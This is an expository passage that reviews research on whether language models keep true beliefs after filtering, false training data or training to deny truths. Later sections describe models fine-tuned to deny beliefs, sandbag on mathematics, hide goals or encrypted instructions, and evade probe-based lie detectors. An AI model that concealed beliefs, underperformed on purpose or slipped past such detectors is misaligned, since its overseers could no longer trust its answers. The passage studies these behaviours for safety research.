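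### Facts a model can work out anyway

A model may still know a fact even if every document that states it is left out of its training data. *Under the Influence* (2026) compared models trained with and without the text that supported particular facts. Removing that text lowered accuracy on those facts by only 3.7 percentage points for a model trained on web text and 3.2 for one trained on Wikipedia. The questions were multiple-choice, so the models may have reached some answers by elimination. They may also have inferred others from the remaining text.

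*Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that models can make such inferences. It trained a model on only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and used this to answer other questions, without seeing the distances again or reasoning in writing. The location of Paris is a redundant truth, and a developer would have to filter out a great deal of geography to keep a model from learning it.

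A filtered model can also use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. They could understand the facts of the field even though they lacked them, which is what a developer would want if the aim is to withhold only those facts.

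### When the training text is false but consistent

Filtering leaves the model without an answer. Training text that consistently gives a false answer is a harder test of the argument's first premise, that good prediction requires tracking the truth.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) created small versions of this situation by training models from scratch on mathematics problems whose solutions were correct only half the time. In some training sets the errors were random, while in others they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. He then measured how much probability each model gave to the correct solution and how much it gave to all the wrong solutions his program could have produced.

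It matters that Krestnikov counted all the errors. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among ten errors. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as any one error, although the model has only copied the proportions in its training text. An earlier version of the paper compared the correct solution with one error at a time and concluded that models favour the truth more strongly when the false account takes longer to describe, as they would if they favoured whichever account was easier to compress. Krestnikov withdrew this claim after counting all the errors. When he increased the number of constants a false rule had to store, from 1 to 64, the correct solution's share of the probability didn't rise.

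In the table, 50 percent means a model has no preference beyond the proportions in its training text. The last row is a check on the measure.

| How the program chose the false solutions | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By a rule that used one visible digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By a rule that used every number in the problem, which the models failed to learn | 54.8% | 54.6% |
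| No false solutions in training | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The models gave extra probability to the truth only when they couldn't predict the errors. Errors that followed a perfectly consistent rule had the same effect as random ones when the rule was too complicated for the models to learn. The figures below 50 percent need careful interpretation, because they could mean that those models were less sure of their arithmetic. The correct solution still got 65 percent in the smaller model when compared with only the false solution that the rule selected.

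One consistent false rule was less successful than the truth. It changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, and a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct version in 55.6 percent of comparisons. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception. Models preferred the false rule more often when it was more common. They preferred it in 72 percent of comparisons when it supplied 60 percent of the solutions, and in 90 percent when it supplied 80 percent.

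Training the models to predict the data did not reward them for preferring correct solutions, even when the errors were random. Half of the training solutions were wrong, so a perfect predictor would give the correct ones exactly half of its probability, whatever the errors were like. The models probably gave them more than half because correct solutions are easier to compute than random errors are to memorise.

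The earlier formula for how much losing a truth worsens a model's predictions leads to the same conclusion. If all the text follows a false account that the model has learned, knowing the truth doesn't improve its predictions, so the formula gives zero. Prediction then requires a model to track what the text treats as true. The first premise therefore needs the further assumption that the text depends on the facts in ways that a false account doesn't capture.

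Training a model on falsehoods doesn't always replace the truth. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite their biology documents with false information, then added the rewritten versions to the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that rewriting each document separately didn't produce a coherent false account. By contrast, the documents Slocum and colleagues used to implant single falsehoods all described the same false world.

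### Why some falsehoods cost more than others

A defender of the first premise can reply that real text differs from Krestnikov's problems, where little else in the text depended on the answers. Many facts leave traces in records that people made independently, and a false account has to fit all of those records.

Little other text depends on an isolated date. Suppose a village bridge opened in 1846, but every document gives the year as 1847. Given the century, a model needs the same log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits to store either year. Someone forging the training text might also have to change a plaque and a notice of the centenary. After that, the false date predicts the text exactly as well as the true one would have.

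Suppose the text says gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The year of a planet at distance r from the sun is proportional to r^1.5 under the true law, but would be proportional to r² under the false one. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as Earth, so its year should last 11.9 Earth years under the true law and 27 under the false one. Centuries of observations match the first figure. A model could store Jupiter's real year as an exception, which takes another 6.6 bits for a two-digit number. But it would need further exceptions for Saturn and for every moon, comet and satellite. A thousand of them would take about 6,600 bits and still wouldn't help predict the path of a newly discovered comet.

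The forger could rewrite the observations too. But under an inverse-cube law, a slight nudge would send a planet spiralling into the sun or away from it, so the forger would also have to explain why the Earth has stayed in orbit.

Krestnikov's results support only part of this reply. Storing more constants didn't make his models less likely to favour a false rule, so the thousand exceptions alone might not stop a model from learning one. The failure to predict new cases is a better reason to expect a model to learn the truth, since his models did favour the truth over errors they couldn't predict. Adding chained verification to the problems made models prefer the correct solution to a consistent error more often, but he measured this only by comparing pairs of solutions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises other supporting work, in which models absorbed more from sources that the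 rest of their training text confirmed than from sources it contradicted.

The reply is weakest for a false account that goes wrong only where few people look. By 1911, astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's law predicts, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. A model trained on the text of that time could predict nearly all of it by using Newton's law and treating Mercury as an exception. *Introducing talkie*, which describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory that accounts for Mercury's orbit. Training a model to match that text would do very little to lead it to the theory.

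Several other models have learned only from old text, but their prediction errors can't show how much outdated beliefs harm their performance. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that a model trained on text from before 1900 has a loss of 1.46 bits per byte on text from that period and 2.04 on later text. A modern Llama model's loss rises by almost the same proportion on text written after its own training data ends. New names and events probably account for much of both increases. A more direct test is to present a model trained on old text with the observations that overturned the physics it learned. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was trained to reason about two of these, the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay, which nineteenth-century physics could not explain.

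### Deciding before training

For fields that developers can separate from the rest, filtering experiments count against the argument's third premise. They show that a model can lack most knowledge of biology or medicine and still do about as well on distant subjects as a model that has it. If removing such a field from a trained model worsens its performance on those subjects, the cause is the removal method or the way that model stored the field.

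This doesn't give the developer of a finished model an easy way to erase anything. The surest way to get the ignorant model is to train again without the field, which takes as much computation as the first training. Selective gradient masking can produce both a knowledgeable and an ignorant model from a single run, but the developer still has to choose the field in advance. Masking also weakens the knowledgeable model. Before Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved part, their model trained with full masking was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85 percent less computation. Looser masking reduced this penalty and still allowed strong removal.

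Prevention also depends on the unwanted knowledge coming from a small part of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering works for precise scientific facts, while other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic language have sometimes made models easier to misuse. The ability to tell true statements from false ones doesn't come from any small part of the text. A developer could prevent it only by making truth useless for prediction throughout the text, for example by forging a consistent false account of everything. The resulting model might predict the forged text perfectly, but it would mispredict the results of real experiments.

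## What training against true statements changes inside a model

Most developers start with a model that has already learned the truths they want it to stop stating, then train it on its outputs. The fourth premise of the argument from capability is that this training masks beliefs instead of erasing them, because masking requires less change to the model.

### Why training might settle on masking

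Developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter slightly at each step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss depends only on the model's outputs, it doesn't directly penalise any belief. Once the model denies with near certainty that Paris is in France, the loss on that denial is close to zero, so further training on it changes little, even if the activations still contain the fact that Paris is in France.

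A toy model shows what can happen before that point. Let x be +1 if a claim is true and −1 if it is false. The early part of the model computes a truth marker, m = bx, and the late part turns the marker into an answer, y = am, where +1 means "true" and −1 means "false". Both a and b start at 1, so every answer is right. A developer now trains the model to give the opposite answers, with the loss

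(y + x)² = (ab + 1)².

The loss is zero whenever ab = −1. Training can reach zero loss by changing a to −1 and keeping the marker, which is masking, or by changing b to −1 so that true claims register as false, which is replacement.

Gradient descent with small steps lowers a and b at the same rate until both are near 0, so the marker fades and the model stops giving answers. This erasure happens only if a and b start exactly equal. If a starts slightly lower, it passes through zero first and the marker recovers, which is masking. If b starts slightly lower, the marker ends up reversed.

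Suppose the developer also rewards a second task that needs the marker to equal x, which adds (b − 1)² to the loss. Gradient descent now ends with a = −1 and b = 1, which is masking. During training, the marker falls to about 60 percent of its strength before the second task restores it fully. Giving the second task less weight makes the marker fade further, but the final result is the same.

The second task represents every other use of the belief that training still rewards. If training rewards no such use, erasing the belief carries no penalty, and the outcome in the toy model depends on the parameters' starting values. The fourth premise therefore needs its clause about rewarding capability. A developer who trained a model only to deny truths would not have this reason to expect its beliefs to survive.

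In a real model, training may also produce masking rather than a changed belief because masking takes a smaller change to the parameters. A belief can depend on many parameters across many layers, while changing a few parameters in late layers may be enough to change an answer. This would also help explain why so much knowledge remained recoverable in Deeb and Roger's unlearning experiments.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding by Lee and colleagues about a model trained to prefer non-toxic text. The training left in place the vectors that promote toxic words and made changes across the network that bypassed them.

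### Misleading prompts

The mildest way to push a model away from the truth is to put falsehoods in its prompt. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so it can't erase anything stored in them. Experiments with misleading prompts can still show how a model that has the right answer ends up giving a wrong one.

Collin Burns, whose theoretical argument supports the first premise, also developed a method for reading truth from activations without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called it contrast-consistent search (CCS). They answered each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the activations for each version. From these they subtracted the average for all "Yes" versions or all "No" versions, to remove the effect of the word itself. They then searched for a probe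 whose probabilities for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, minimised

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is near 0, so it penalizes a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

To mislead the models, Burns and colleagues began the prompts with questions followed by wrong answers. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The CCS probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so the probe could still detect the right answers when the model gave wrong ones. But the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so this result rests mainly on one model.

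Later reviews found the method weak. It can pick up features other than truth, and most of its success seems to come from the paired statements rather than the consistency condition. The search also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading scored better on the test questions, so no probe could score below 50 percent.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) misled 11 models more strongly by giving them up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, with the labels consistently switched. They then applied each model's final decoding step to the activations at earlier layers to get the answer the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

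In the model GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and switched examples until about layer 13, where the two accuracies began to diverge. The table gives the average accuracy over 14 sets of questions when the researchers disabled different parts of the model after layer 16.

| Parts disabled after layer 16 | Correct examples | Switched examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Whole layers | 64.0% | 47.7% |
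| Attention heads only | 64.5% | 47.6% |
| Small neural networks only | 65.8% | 38.0% |

After switched examples, GPT-J scored 10 points higher without its late layers, and nearly all of the difference came from the attention heads. The same change raised GPT2-XL's score by only 2.7 points and GPT-NeoX's by 0.9. The shortened GPT-J still scored 16 points lower after switched examples than after correct ones, so the switched examples had already affected its answers by layer 16.

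Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual attention heads that attended to the labels of similar earlier examples and made those labels more likely. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between correct and switched examples, with little loss of accuracy after correct ones. The researchers had selected the heads on a toy task, so the heads' effect was not specific to one task. The rest of the gap may have remained because other components also copied the false labels.

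These heads existed before anyone trained the model to give wrong answers. If a model already has components in its late layers that can override a better answer, training against a true statement might only have to strengthen them.

A prompt can also mislead a model with a single false assumption. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested the Italian model Minerva-7B on 25 facts. The model went along with the falsehood for 18 of them when the prompt assumed it and asked about something else, but for between one and four when the prompt stated it and then asked for the truth.

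Davide and Collovà also examined 25 cases in which the model gave the false answer but the true one could still be decoded from its activations. Deleting the direction for the false word restored the right answer in 11 cases, while deleting a random direction or the direction for an unrelated word restored it in none. In those 11 cases, the model could still produce the true answer, but the falsehood had suppressed it. This was a small experiment on one model.

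The researchers also deleted the direction used by a truth probe with 77 percent accuracy, and again this restored no right answers. They conclude that a representation can be readable without controlling what a model writes. That is true in general, but this test is weak evidence for it, because there is little reason to expect that removing a marker of truth would make a model more truthful.

### Ordinary post-training

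Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant. It changes the model's parameters, but developers don't usually use it to train against true statements. Du and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, including the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

They fitted truth probes to each version and tested them on six sets of statements, including some about cities, inventors and chemical elements. On the assistant's activations, the base model's probe came within 4 percentage points of the assistant's own probe on every set. It scored slightly higher on cities, at 95.9 percent to 94.7. Pushing the assistant's activations along the base model's truth direction changed the assistant's answers about as effectively as pushing them along the assistant's own.

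The direction for refusing requests changed much more than the truth direction. Deleting the assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 percent, but deleting the base model's refusal direction from the assistant instead left them at 95 percent. This large change is unsurprising, because developers train assistants to refuse such requests. The truth direction stayed nearly the same, but the developers also wanted the assistant to be truthful, so this comparison doesn't show how much training against the truth would change it.

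Du and colleagues also copied activations between the base model and the assistant. They replaced some of the activations for a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", with those from a true statement about Paris, and measured how far the answer moved towards "true". Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the assistant, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had therefore kept the old representations of facts usable while adding new ones. A probe fitted before post-training could miss a belief that the model later held only in a new form.

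### Training to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models directly on wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training answers were correct when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and contained a systematic error when the name Bob appeared. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

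Mallen and colleagues fitted linear probes in Alice's contexts and tested how well they ranked true answers above false ones in Bob's. On their scale, 0 percent matches a probe fitted to Bob's answers in his own contexts, and 100 percent matches a probe fitted to the truth in Alice's. The best method scored 89 percent, and 75 percent when they fitted it only to easy questions and tested it on hard ones.

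CCS did worse on the harder test, recovering 54 percent. A method that uses the same paired statements without the consistency condition also recovered 54 percent, which supports the reviewers who credited the pairs.

A probe fitted to the correct answers in Bob's own contexts recovered 98 percent, so almost all the linearly readable information about the truth was still there while the model gave Bob's answers. It was harder to find with a probe fitted in other contexts. Those probes transferred best in the middle layers, and in later layers they sometimes followed the model's answer instead of the truth. We would expect this if training had mainly changed how the model used the truth near the end of its computation.

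For addition, the model may have kept the right sum because it needed it to work out Bob's wrong one. But this can't explain the results on a task where Bob decided whether one sentence contradicted another just by checking for words such as "not" and "never". The model could give Bob's answers without knowing the right ones, yet the best method still recovered 86 percent of the gap on hard questions.

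Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned most of the quirky models through a small, restricted change to their parameters. When they allowed all the parameters to change, the best method still recovered most of the truth on hard questions, but the share fell from 76 to 69 percent, averaged over the models they compared.

Alice's contexts reward the model for continuing to use the truth, as the second task does in the toy model. Quirky models therefore test the fourth premise under conditions that favour it. A harder test would train a model only on Bob's answers, with nothing that rewards knowing the right ones.

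### Models trained to deny what they believe

The main evidence against an easy version of the fourth premise comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to deny things they treated as true in their written reasoning. They built the models on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, which write out their reasoning before answering. Some learned to treat the user as female, or as male, while denying that they knew the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English, or invented academic citations, and denied it.

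The researchers kept only responses in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They had trained the models on such reasoning, so it might not reflect what the models actually computed. The researchers therefore also set new tasks that drew on the belief indirectly. One was to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the form of "pleased" depends on the speaker's gender. Among the models with a belief about gender, the older Qwen version acted on it in 60 percent of such tasks and the newer version in 78 percent. On new mathematics questions, the models trained to underperform reasoned about doing so 94 percent of the time.

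Cooney and colleagues then tried four lie detectors. Two were probes, one reading activations while the model answered and the other when it replied to "did you lie?". The third used patterns in the token probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The researchers fitted these three detectors afresh to each trained model.

The table compares these detectors on lies the original models were prompted to tell and on the trained denials. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector identifies and the share of honest answers it clears. The ranking score is the one Vicidomini used, applied here to lies and honest answers. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

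| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained denials | Ranking score, prompted lies | Ranking score, trained denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Activations after "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes' ranking scores fell less than their balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy, unlike the ranking score, depends on a threshold for calling an answer a lie, which the researchers set using ordinary answers. Both probes therefore still received some information about lying, but the threshold was wrong for the trained models.

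The fourth detector was another language model, which read the written reasoning and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

### Three explanations for the drop

The drop alone doesn't show that training erased or changed a belief. Training may have done so, leaving the models without the belief when they denied it. The models may also have still held the belief, but in a form that the detectors could not read. Or the detectors may have been too narrow from the start, working on false answers to trivia questions but not on denials about the user or the model itself. Each explanation predicts different results on three tests.

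| Test | Belief altered | Belief stored differently | Detector too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the detector on the original model, with only a prompt telling it to make the same denials | Works | Works | Fails |
| Set indirect tasks that need the belief | The model does not act on it | The model acts on it | The model acts on it |
| Fit a new probe in the trained model to the belief itself | Fails | Works, along a new direction | Works, along the original direction |

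Cooney and colleagues ran the first test on the models with a belief about gender. The probe that read activations during the answer and the detector based on unrelated questions both did about as badly when the denials came only from a prompt as when they came from training, so their failure is poor evidence about what training changed. The probe that used "did you lie?" still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted versions, so training probably caused its drop.

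The two main explanations for that probe's result are that the belief changed or that the model now stores it differently. The indirect tasks are evidence that the belief hasn't disappeared, since a model that translates the sentence as a woman would say it is using a belief about the user's gender. By the working definition of belief, that is evidence of masking. But the models didn't act on the belief in every task, and a model might use it when translating but not when asked about it directly. The reasoning before the denials suggests that the models do use it when asked directly, but only if that reasoning is faithful.

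The third test would help most here, because the detectors looked for lying and not for the belief the model was denying. A model could represent the user as female and say it doesn't know the user's gender, without having a general marker for "this answer is a lie". The drop may mean that training changed the marker or that the marker was never very general.

There is some evidence that researchers can read hidden content directly. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt, but the researchers recovered it from both the model's behaviour and its activations. Cooney and colleagues caution that such a model may have learned which hints to give without holding a belief about the word, so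 this test is imperfect too.

They raise the same doubt about much of the earlier research. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal or misreport something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If the models lacked those beliefs, they were not lying, so a detector that found no lie was right and one that reported a lie was responding to something else.

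The beliefs in this study also differ from the ones the argument from capability is mainly about. The models learned that the user was female not in pretraining but in the same fine-tuning that taught them to deny it and rewarded them for acting on it. The results are therefore strong evidence that current detectors can miss a belief that affects a model's behaviour, and weaker evidence about what happens to long-established knowledge when developers train against it.

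### How much truth further training restores

Researchers can also test for masking by making a model more honest in general and seeing whether it starts to state the truth. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues did this in five settings in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic. In two settings, an ordinary Claude model gave false answers because of its prompt. In the other three, fine-tuning had taught a Claude model to conceal an encrypted instruction it was following, a goal, or, when a password was missing, its ability to solve mathematics problems.

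On average, the models gave honest answers 27 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues then trained them to respond honestly to prompts that encouraged deception, using material unrelated to the five settings. This raised the average to 52 percent, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 percent.

The training material contained none of the answers, so the facts the models began to report must have come from knowledge they still had, as in a relearning test. Steering activations towards honesty worked less well than these simpler methods. Asking the model to judge its own statements also detected lies better than truth probes did, with a ranking score of 0.82. That fits the evidence that a model can retain a truth that is hard to detect with a probe.

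These are averages over all five settings, two of which involved no training to lie, so they don't measure how much truth survives such training. The mathematics setting also shows how hard it can be to establish what a model believes. Fine-tuning had taught the model to imitate a weaker one when the password was absent. When Wang and colleagues had it write the user's next message, it acknowledged the error in 77 percent of its wrong solutions, but it also called 40 percent of its correct solutions wrong. It had some ability to recognise its errors, but its admissions were not reliable evidence of what it believed.

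The 65 percent is a lower limit on how often the models still had the truth. The other 35 percent could include beliefs that training had altered, or truths that general honesty training failed to bring out. For separate facts, a relearning test could help tell these two cases apart.
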